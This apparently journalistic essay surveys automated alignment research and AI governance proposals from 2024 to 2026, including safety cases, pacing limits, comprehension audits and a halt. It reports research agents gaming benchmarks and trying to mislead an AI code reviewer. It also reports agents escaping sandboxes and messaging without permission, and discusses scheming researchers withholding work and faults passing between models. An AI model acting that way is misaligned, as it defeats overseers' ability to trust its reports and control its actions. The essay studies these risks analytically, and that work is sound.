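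The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI system invents new situations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the response. But when agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This suggests that developers need several different measures of a fault before they can trust a fix.

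Chen and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper that the fixes made the models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases. For five of the faults, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 percentage points. Each method had to pass a check on the model's general abilities, but the check would miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic announced that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but such a check can't establish that.

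### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. The participants had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea and proposed 30, covering seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

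The agents could see their scores and try again, while the people had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. If random error has a standard deviation of two percentage points, the luckiest of 150 equally good methods will look about five points better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as a case for dividing the work rather than as a direct contest. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would search for methods, and people would refine what the agents find.

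The agents were cheap enough to make this attractive. Each cost about $4 an hour in model use, so running five for 48 hours cost $960, not including the chips. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, so an idea that took eight hours cost $1,200. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that agents tried, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. In ten cases, they built training data that imitated the benchmarks, and in eight they tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve their code. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for the fault it targeted, and that was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked.

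This was much better than the April result, but the count includes only the cheating that the monitor recognised. The researchers, the reviewer and the monitor all ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have had the same blind spots. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### A model that helps to align its successor

In a final test, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. They asked Sonnet 5 to create training data that would reduce all ten faults at once. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

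This is close to the evidence needed to support the reply to the argument, because a weaker model quickly helped to align a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was working directly towards a higher Petri score, and the final comparison used the same audit. Anthropic's usual training presumably had to achieve many things that the audit didn't measure. Sonnet 5 was also only slightly weaker than the model it was training, so the test doesn't show what would happen across a larger gap.

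Chen and colleagues did not test whether the fixes would survive a long period of further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Their agents also could not work on faults that nobody can yet measure. Some of those faults may be too rare or mild to notice in current models but dangerous in later ones.

Slow experiments could also become a problem. In 48 hours, an agent can complete 96 half-hour training runs back to back, but only one experiment that takes two days. The unauthorised message board at OpenAI developed over weeks of training, and a half-hour experiment on a small model would be unlikely to reproduce anything like it. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is usually quicker.

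### Which research people can check

The agents in both experiments had a number to improve. Carlsmith explained why this matters in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), where he sorted research by how people judge it.

- In "number-go-up" research, people check whether a score has improved. Reducing a model's rate of flattery on a benchmark is one example.
- In normal science, people have to interpret experiments, but they can test each interpretation by making new predictions. Much of the work on what happens inside neural networks is like this.
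- In conceptual research, neither an experiment nor a formal proof settles the question before people need the answer. They can only think and argue about it. Deciding whether a collection of tests is good enough to justify using a dangerous system is partly a question of this kind.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that relies on experiments, because scientists have a good record of judging such work. He is more worried about conceptual research, since philosophers and futurists often have long disagreements that they can't find a way to settle. Mistakes could also be harder to recover from. A developer can start again if a bad idea ruins an ordinary training run, but may not get a second chance after a mistake in the case for using a dangerous system.

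He proposes automating experimental research first, then using a great deal of it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For instance, researchers could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still mark. The results would give some evidence of how well it would do on problems too hard for them to mark. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results. A technique that helps people judge work outside their own expertise might also help them judge work that no human expert fully understands.

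Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, classifies the work somewhat differently, grouping benchmark design with conceptual research even though people usually do it as part of experiments. By this classification, agents in both Anthropic experiments did the easier part, because people had already decided what to measure. Chen and colleagues checked each benchmark by reading about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses.

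### Convincing mistakes

Automated research could also go wrong without any bad intentions. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that honest AI systems could still produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that their successor is safe. If developers train a system to produce research that reviewers approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice.

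In most sciences, someone eventually discovers such a mistake when a later experiment fails. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on this, because people may discover the mistake only when they use a misaligned system that they believed was safe. The first-try worry therefore also applies to the research that was supposed to answer it.

Combining results is another source of error. Suppose a developer starts with a 50% chance that a new model is hiding its goals, and each of ten papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same assumption, so that the other nine add nothing to the first, it falls only to 33%. AI researchers trained on the same data and with the same reward model (a model that scores answers during training) may be especially likely to share assumptions, and they could write far more papers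 than people can compare.

Bowkis and colleagues support this mainly by argument. They cite cases of models cheating on impossible coding tasks or claiming to have finished them, but those faults are fairly easy to catch. Nobody has shown that automated research produces more hidden errors than human research. Carlsmith's experiments on judging difficult work could help show whether it does, if people know the right answers to enough suitably difficult questions.

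### If the researcher is misaligned

A misaligned AI researcher poses a different problem because it may try to get flawed work through review. Carlsmith calls an AI system "scheming" if it hides its aims in order to gain power. He compares the people checking its work to a manager reviewing a programmer's code. A manager who is good at catching honest mistakes may still miss a bug the programmer tried to hide. A scheming system could also withhold its best ideas, which no review of its finished work would reveal.

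Carlsmith sees three ways to automate alignment research despite this danger. The first systems capable of doing the research might not scheme. If they do scheme, developers might detect and prevent it. If that fails, people might still get useful work from a scheming system by checking its results very thoroughly, making it do its best work and blocking its other opportunities to cause harm. He calls this last option scary and would rather look for a different plan, such as slowing AI development. If anyone tried it, he would want it to be temporary.

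In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein thought that nobody could safely ask a system with an incentive to deceive its programmers how to remove that incentive. Carlsmith is slightly more open to asking, but only where people can check the answer without trusting the system. He is much less hopeful about getting conceptual research from a scheming system, which is close to the 2014 view.

Soares and Fallenstein differ more from Carlsmith over research that people don't yet know how to judge. Soares and Fallenstein thought that people needed certain theoretical insights before handing such work to machines. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can first build a trustworthy human-level researcher, mostly through experiments, and then use it to help with the theory. In the Anthropic experiments, agents did useful experimental work under supervision, which supports the first part of his plan.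 The agents had no conceptual problem to solve, so the experiments don't test whether such a system can help with theory.

Developers also need a way to tell whether a system is trustworthy enough for the job. The alignment researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public benchmark for this, and the field has not agreed on what would be good enough.

### How a fault could reach the next model

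If a misaligned system does research, the damage may outlast it, because the system could pass a fault to its successor through training data, code, or the graders that decide which answers to reward.

The best evidence concerns training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which one language model acts as a teacher and another as a student. The researchers might tell the teacher that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They train the student on those numbers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers "cat", and may do so as enthusiastically as the teacher.

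Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in one of Google's Gemma models. A person who checked the training data for signs of the trait would find nothing to remove.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of further training that uses less computing power because it adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves most of the original model unchanged. If that is right, the danger may be smaller when a laboratory trains a whole model. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service for further training works. The explanation is therefore less certain for the GPT models, where Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably.

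These experiments show that a trait can pass between models through data that seem unrelated to it. A tendency to deceive might pass in this way from one generation of a company's models to a more capable one during normal training, but that is still conjecture. The possibility deserves attention because models already create training data for their successors, as Sonnet 5 did for Opus 4.8. In that case the best data came from simple templates and public datasets, which may leave less room for hidden traits than text a model writes freely.

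The evidence about code is less direct. Suppose a model tends to overstate its own success, and a developer asks it to write a filter for training examples. The filter might keep reports of success and discard admissions of failure, and the next model would then learn the same habit, even if neither model was plotting anything. The eight attempts to mislead the code reviewer show that agents sometimes misdescribe their methods, but nobody has traced a fault in one model to code written by an earlier one.

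A grader could have a wider effect because many models may learn from the same one. If it scores confident answers higher, all those models could become overconfident. Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar problem once agents design their own measures of alignment, since a flaw in one measure could affect all the research that relies on it. Transformer compares this to a game of telephone, in which "check your work carefully" gradually turns into an instruction to make the work look carefully checked. These accounts are plausible, but they are arguments about what could happen.

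People and AI systems may remove inherited faults between generations, so not every fault is permanent. Suppose a fault has a 90% chance of passing to the next model, and tests find and remove it half the time. It has a 45% chance of surviving each generation and a 9% chance of surviving three. If tests catch it only one time in ten, it has an 81% chance of surviving each generation and a 53% chance of surviving three. The second case is more likely if the faulty model helps write the tests.

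Better methods can also carry over to later models. The training methods that agents found on small models in August also worked on larger ones, and a more honest model might do more trustworthy research on its successor. Whether what carries over helps or harms later models depends mostly on how well people can tell a good correction from one that only looks good.

### Whether checking can keep up

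Wen and colleagues have so far spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent proposing their own. In August the agents had to describe each method in a short paper before they saw its result, so that people could follow the work and the agents could not change their explanation afterwards.

This advantage may not last. Wen and colleagues expect ideas to become harder to verify if developers train research agents only to get good results. Lermen points to the volume of work, estimating that 10,000 agents could write about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A thousand people reading full-time could read about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth as much. If the number of agents grows with the world's computing power, he expects the gap to be about a hundred times larger after four years.

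People can check AI systems' work by reading summaries, repeating important experiments and inspecting a random sample, without reading every word. But if AI systems write the summaries and choose which experiments matter, people need reasons to trust those systems. As Lermen observes, a trustworthy overseer is one of the things alignment research is supposed to produce.

Lermen also expects automation to help capability research more than alignment research, because capabilities are easier to score. Wen and colleagues say that the main bottleneck in alignment research is now designing good evaluations rather than proposing and testing ideas. METR tried without success to have models design evaluations, which suggests that AI systems can't yet take over that work.

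Amdahl's law shows how much this could matter. Suppose people spend 80% of an alignment project finding a method and 20% checking it. If agents make the first part 50 times faster but checking takes as long as before, the project goes only 4.6 times faster. If capability research meanwhile goes ten times faster, alignment falls behind. If AI also makes checking five times faster, the project goes about 18 times faster and alignment can keep up.

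The faster checks would also have to catch as many faults as the slower ones. Developers can measure this for faults they plant themselves, but not for faults nobody has thought of.

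## What is now demanded before the next system is built, 2024 to 2026

In 2014 MIRI's researchers wanted people to understand why a powerful system would behave well before relying on it. The companies that later built large models mostly tested them after training and before release. They have since begun to check models earlier, because a model can now do damage before release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during the development of any model that reached a "Critical" level of danger, even if the company never planned to release it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI and Anthropic proposed much broader rules.

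The main proposals differ in what someone has to show, to whom, and before which step.

| Proposal | What someone has to show | To whom | Before which step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal guarantee | A proof that the system meets a written specification, given a model of the world | Anyone who can run a proof checker | Using the system |
| Safety case | An argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable | So far, mainly the company's own reviewers | Continuing a training run or using the model more widely |
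| Pacing | Safeguards good enough for the next level of capability | Auditors or a government agency | Training or using a more capable model |
| Comprehension audit | That the staff responsible understand the work they approved | Independent auditors | Using anything that depends on the work |
| Halt | That people can build a more capable system safely | The governments that agreed to the halt | Building that system |

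Only the formal guarantee offers assurance at the level of a proof. Safety cases and pacing mostly move testing earlier, though a safety case can include a proof. A comprehension audit is also a test, but of people. A halt provides no assurance by itself, and its supporters want it because they think nobody has enough assurance.

### Formal guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) made the best-known modern demand for proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want developers to combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that others can check, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

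For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification might require the chance of dangerously low blood sugar in any year to stay below one in a million. A simpler program could reject any dose that came without a proof that it met the specification, so nobody would have to understand the neural network that suggests the doses. As long as people keep the same proof checker, they avoid the Löbian obstacle, because no system has to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound.

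AI could make this much easier. Finding a long proof is hard, but a small program can check each step of a finished one. A developer can therefore accept a proof from an AI system it doesn't trust, because an invalid proof will fail the check. If the system produces a thousand bad proofs before a good one, the developer loses only computing time.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help people decide what to prove. A programmer might ask for a proof that a sorting routine's output is always in order, but a routine that always returns an empty list would meet that specification. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A missing requirement like this is easy to notice for a sorting routine, but much harder to notice for an AI system that designs its successor. Proving that the successor will not deceive its users would require a mathematical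 definition of deception, and an AI system searching for a provable design might find one that meets the formal requirement but still deceives people.

The world model is just as difficult. Doctors can compare a model of blood sugar with patients' records, but a world model for a superhuman AI system has to describe how people and other AI systems will respond to actions nobody has seen before. The transfer problem then reappears, because the world model may no longer be accurate in those conditions.

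Proofs may be more useful for the software around a model. OpenAI's agents found several ways out of their sandboxes in 2026, so a proof that a sandbox has no exit would be worth having. But someone would still have to install the sandbox correctly. The model that reached the internet in September did so through a configuration error, which a proof about the sandbox's code would not necessarily have ruled out.

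The plans that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in November 2026 do not require formal guarantees. Some researchers hope that AI will eventually supply them. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, suggest that people could work with systems that are superhuman at machine-learning theory to develop provably safe AI. But people would then have to rely on a very capable system before they had the proof.

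### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The writer starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller ones, and explains how the evidence supports each. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and engineers have since used it for cars, hospitals and tall buildings.

For a training run, the main claim might be that agents won't harm anyone outside the company. The developer could argue that the sandbox has no route to the internet, that a monitor would detect an agent looking for one, and that staff would stop the run in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as a test in which a team of AI agents tried to escape and failed. A reader can then see which claim would lose its support if a test proves unreliable.

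In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and investigations of misbehaviour. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its reason, that AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability, is close to MIRI's old objection to relying on tests.

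By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and divided a model's life into research, internal use and release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This is a real change from checking a model only before release, but OpenAI still assesses the safety of its own models.

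Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, had already criticised how AI researchers use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* compares AI safety cases with those in older industries. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design. They also test how it copes with a bird strike, but that test is only one part of the argument for its safety. Most AI safety cases start after the developer has built the model, and rely on tests that found nothing wrong as evidence that it is safe.

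Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin before development and continue until the developer retires the system. A company might then have to justify using a design that makes a model more capable but hides its reasoning. They also found a published template that gives evidence for the claim "this AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack" but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Without that argument, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision someone has already made.

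OpenAI's proposal answers part of this criticism, because the company has to make its case during training. But reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, so much of the design is settled by then. Starting earlier would help, but AI would still differ greatly from aviation. Engineers can usually explain why a design choice makes an engine safer. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a model will generalise, so even a very thorough safety case would have to rely heavily on tests.

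Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure whether OpenAI's plan would be enough but thought it would be far better than current practice if fully implemented. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he also mentions that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a shared standards body by early 2027. If that body could reject a safety case, a company would have to convince someone other than its own staff.

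### A pledge to pause and the call for pacing

A company that stops to make its safety case may lose ground to one that doesn't. For several years, companies tried to deal with this through voluntary promises. In one kind, the if-then commitment, a company promises that if its models become capable of something dangerous, it will have certain safeguards in place before going further.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended making such commitments before anyone had worked out the details. He thought rigorous research on AI risks could easily take decades to mature, so companies should publish rough commitments early, notice what goes wrong and revise them, much as they test and revise their products.

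A company can also weaken its own rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Such a pledge is hardest to keep when several companies are close competitors, which is also when each has the least time for testing.

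On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026), it urged the industry to deliberately slow the development of new capabilities until safety research could catch up. This can be reconciled with the February decision, because Anthropic was unwilling to promise that it would stop alone but would accept a slower pace if its rivals had to as well.

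Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described other executives and researchers at the leading companies who held a similar view and increasingly doubted that they could safely slow the race by themselves. Pachocki wanted to turn voluntary commitments into mandatory "safety bars" that a developer would have to meet before continuing. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Until then, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Three days after his essay, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) announced that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do.

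There is also a legal reason to involve governments, since competitors who agree to hold back their products can run into antitrust law.

### Amodei's waiting period

In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in detail. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block training as well as release. Independent evaluators would have much the same access as employees.

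The most direct response to automated AI research is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could use a much more capable new model for safety work but not to improve the next generation. A regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic has begun with a shorter trial of 14 days after training ends, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Lifland and colleagues also proposed a compulsory delay of this kind earlier in 2026.

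The July incident gives some idea of how long a wait would need to be. OpenAI's agents left their first unauthorised message 68 days before the alert that led the company to investigate. A 14-day wait starting with that message would have ended on the day an agent first gained forbidden internet access, and a 60-day wait would have ended eight days before the alert. A 90-day wait would have left about three weeks to respond. Better monitoring could make a short wait more useful, but people would have to know what to look for.

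A wait of 60 to 90 days could slow development substantially. If a laboratory needs 13 weeks to train each model and wants that model's help with the next, the wait would extend each generation to between 22 and 26 weeks, and the laboratory would produce about two generations a year instead of four. The slowdown might be smaller in practice, because the laboratory could keep using its older models for research during the wait.

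A 90-day waiting period eases the time limit but does much less about the first critical try, because a system hiding its intentions might behave well for the whole period.

Amodei also wants regulators to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety, but he doesn't propose specific thresholds. In the meantime, Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready. Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He concedes that self-regulation is inadequate, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone.

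Mowshowitz doubts that the standards Amodei wants others to copy are nearly high enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Amodei must believe good management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because otherwise Anthropic's strategy would make no sense. Amodei's approach has worked fairly well for current models. To apply it to much stronger ones, someone has to decide how strong a model can be before careful management is no longer enough.

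### Where to put the limit

OpenAI suggested a way to define that level on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed that companies compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. OpenAI publishes its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × [log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ]

Here *N* is the number of tokens, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. With natural logarithms, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 37% and 40% for the correct token. OpenAI's models developed powerful abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity after the score fell below 0.8, which corresponds to a probability of about 45%.

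Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score not to exceed until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects AI to help with this work, but not quickly enough to keep up with possible improvements in pretraining. That is a significant reason to doubt that AI will speed up correction as much as development.

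Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a broader proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. A developer would have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. This is a sensible place to start, because good results mean little if the tests no longer work.

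They also want limits on how far AI systems surpass people, even if developers align them perfectly, because something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. This demand goes further than the early case for proof, since a proof that a system was aligned would not be enough to permit building it. They would relax the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

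Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a basis for such limits. It measures pretraining, but much recent progress came from later stages of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI trained its models to reason at length, which made them far more capable. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed most of that change. Altman and Brockman propose combining it with other evaluations. That would help, but those evaluations can become too easy to measure further progress, and they can lead a model to cheat.

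Different companies' scores are also hard to compare, as Microsoft's head of AI objected in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code, and that the company hasn't explained how anyone would enforce the limits. Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date.

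The largest problem, as Pachocki himself says, is that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. If developers agreed to stop at 0.70, a dangerous ability might already have appeared at 0.72. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed made a related objection to all such limits, saying that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger people are worried about.

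### Whether people understand the work

A company can meet every limit on its models while its staff gradually lose track of how they are building them. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that he barely looked at raw code any more. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote him as an example of the problem and propose examining the researchers themselves.

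An independent auditor would choose a piece of research, such as a new dataset or a change to the training method, and question the people who approved it. The session would resemble a doctoral oral exam and might last 90 minutes. The staff would have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, without consulting an AI system. The auditor would give little notice, to find out whether the staff understood the work when they approved it.

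If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to stop using anything that depended on it, internally or externally, until someone could. After repeated failures, a team could lose its permission to release work, and the company might have to withdraw earlier changes. Individual researchers would not be punished, which should make them less tempted to bluff.

A small random sample of audits would probably reveal poor understanding if it were common. If a fraction *f* of projects would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding one. If only one in 20 would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Random audits are much better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding a single project that nobody understands.

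Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations to find out whether people now review code less attentively. Regular contributors submitted nearly three times as much code in mid-2026 as in early 2024. Human reviewers wrote fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines, even on changes with no sign of AI use. Together, these figures suggest that reviewers left about as many comments as before, but spread them over far more code. The evidence is only suggestive, because people may leave fewer comments when code improves, and leading companies may review their work differently.

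The audits also leave out the hardest question, why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can answer it reliably. A team might understand its training method perfectly and still produce a model that hides its goals. The audits would instead preserve people's ability to notice and correct faults, which matters more if AI systems do most of the work. No leading company has tried them yet, and Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot that has no power to stop anything.

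Weston and Foerster, both then at Meta, instead proposed *co-improvement*, in which developers train AI systems to collaborate with human researchers rather than replace them. Researchers and AI would choose problems, plan experiments and interpret results together, and new benchmarks would measure how well a system collaborates. Weston and Foerster argue that this would be both safer and faster than leaving AI to improve itself.

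The evidence on speed is mixed. Agents that worked on known alignment faults did no better when they started from a human idea. In open-ended research, agents gave up on good ideas too early, and human judgement would probably have helped. If people eventually slow the work down, co-improvement will face the same competitive pressure as a pause. Weston and Foerster don't specify a test that a developer must pass before continuing, so their proposal is more a research direction than a safeguard.

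### What governments would need to see

Many existing rules apply mainly when a company releases a model, but automated AI research happens earlier. Chan and colleagues argue that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover this internal work or don't specify what companies must report. They suggest that companies tell governments and auditors how much of their research is done by AI, how quickly their models are improving, and how people supervise the most important decisions. Companies could also be required to report how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research, which would improve the weak estimates of how fast automated research could progress.

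Governments could then require outside evaluation before a company uses a new model internally. They could place inspectors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. Chan and colleagues also consider limits on how fast capabilities can increase, and ways to pause particular research in data centres. Some tests might have to take place on computers disconnected from outside networks.

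A government could abuse these powers, for instance by slowing every company except one it favours. Delay would also postpone medical treatments and other benefits. Chan and colleagues still want governments to prepare the powers in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary lawmaking.

Bodkin and colleagues also discuss a separate proposal by Chan and others, in which a company would instruct an AI system to sabotage the company's research and see whether the usual checks catch it. This would test the people and systems that are supposed to find faults. A company could repeat the test with each new model before giving it any real work, although a model acting on instructions may not behave like one with its own reasons to hide.

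### MIRI's call for a halt

MIRI wants governments to agree to halt development of more capable general AI, and to enforce the agreement by tracking the specialised chips that training requires. It doubts that alignment research will succeed in time for the first critical try. The halt has to be international because one company stopping would not help much if others continued.

Uncertainty about capability thresholds strengthens this case. Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's perplexity figures by noting that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear where. Pachocki treats the same uncertainty as a reason to agree on limits and improve monitoring before crossing them, but someone who believes that one wrong guess could be fatal would see it as a reason not to build the next system at all.

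Amodei rejects a halt as neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to develop powerful AI first. This is a strong objection to a halt by democracies alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that includes China and that each side can verify. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety. Enforcing a slower pace would require many of the same inspection tools as enforcing a halt, and nobody has yet shown that those tools would work well enough.

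Another objection is that safety research might stall too. Pachocki points out that useful alignment methods have often come from general progress in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback helped make the first AI assistants possible, and nobody could monitor a model's written reasoning until models could reason in writing. But researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models. For example, they could study how agents came to cooperate without permission, or how to detect a fault that nobody has measured.

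Pachocki thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and malicious people could use AI to design pathogens. Powerful, aligned AI could find security flaws, stop rogue agents and invent new defences. If one developer stopped while others continued, the world might face dangerous systems without adequate protection.

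Part of this argument doesn't require more capable models. Pachocki himself writes that there is a narrow window to secure critical systems with the best models already available. That work could continue during a halt, and a halt observed everywhere would mean fewer new threats to defend against. The argument is strongest if someone is likely to break an agreement to halt, because an illegal project could then produce a system that existing defences can't stop.

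It also depends on the defensive AI being aligned. If developers can't tell whether a stronger model is trustworthy, putting it in charge of security may add another danger. Pachocki recognises this risk and warns against using the need for defence as an excuse for recklessness. He therefore wants developers to continue only as fast as their confidence in safety allows.

A strict pacing rule could in principle have the same result as a halt. If regulators blocked each new level of capability until people could monitor it reliably, and nobody ever found a way to monitor it, development of stronger systems would stop. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. MIRI would stop development now, while OpenAI would continue up to a first limit that nobody has yet chosen.
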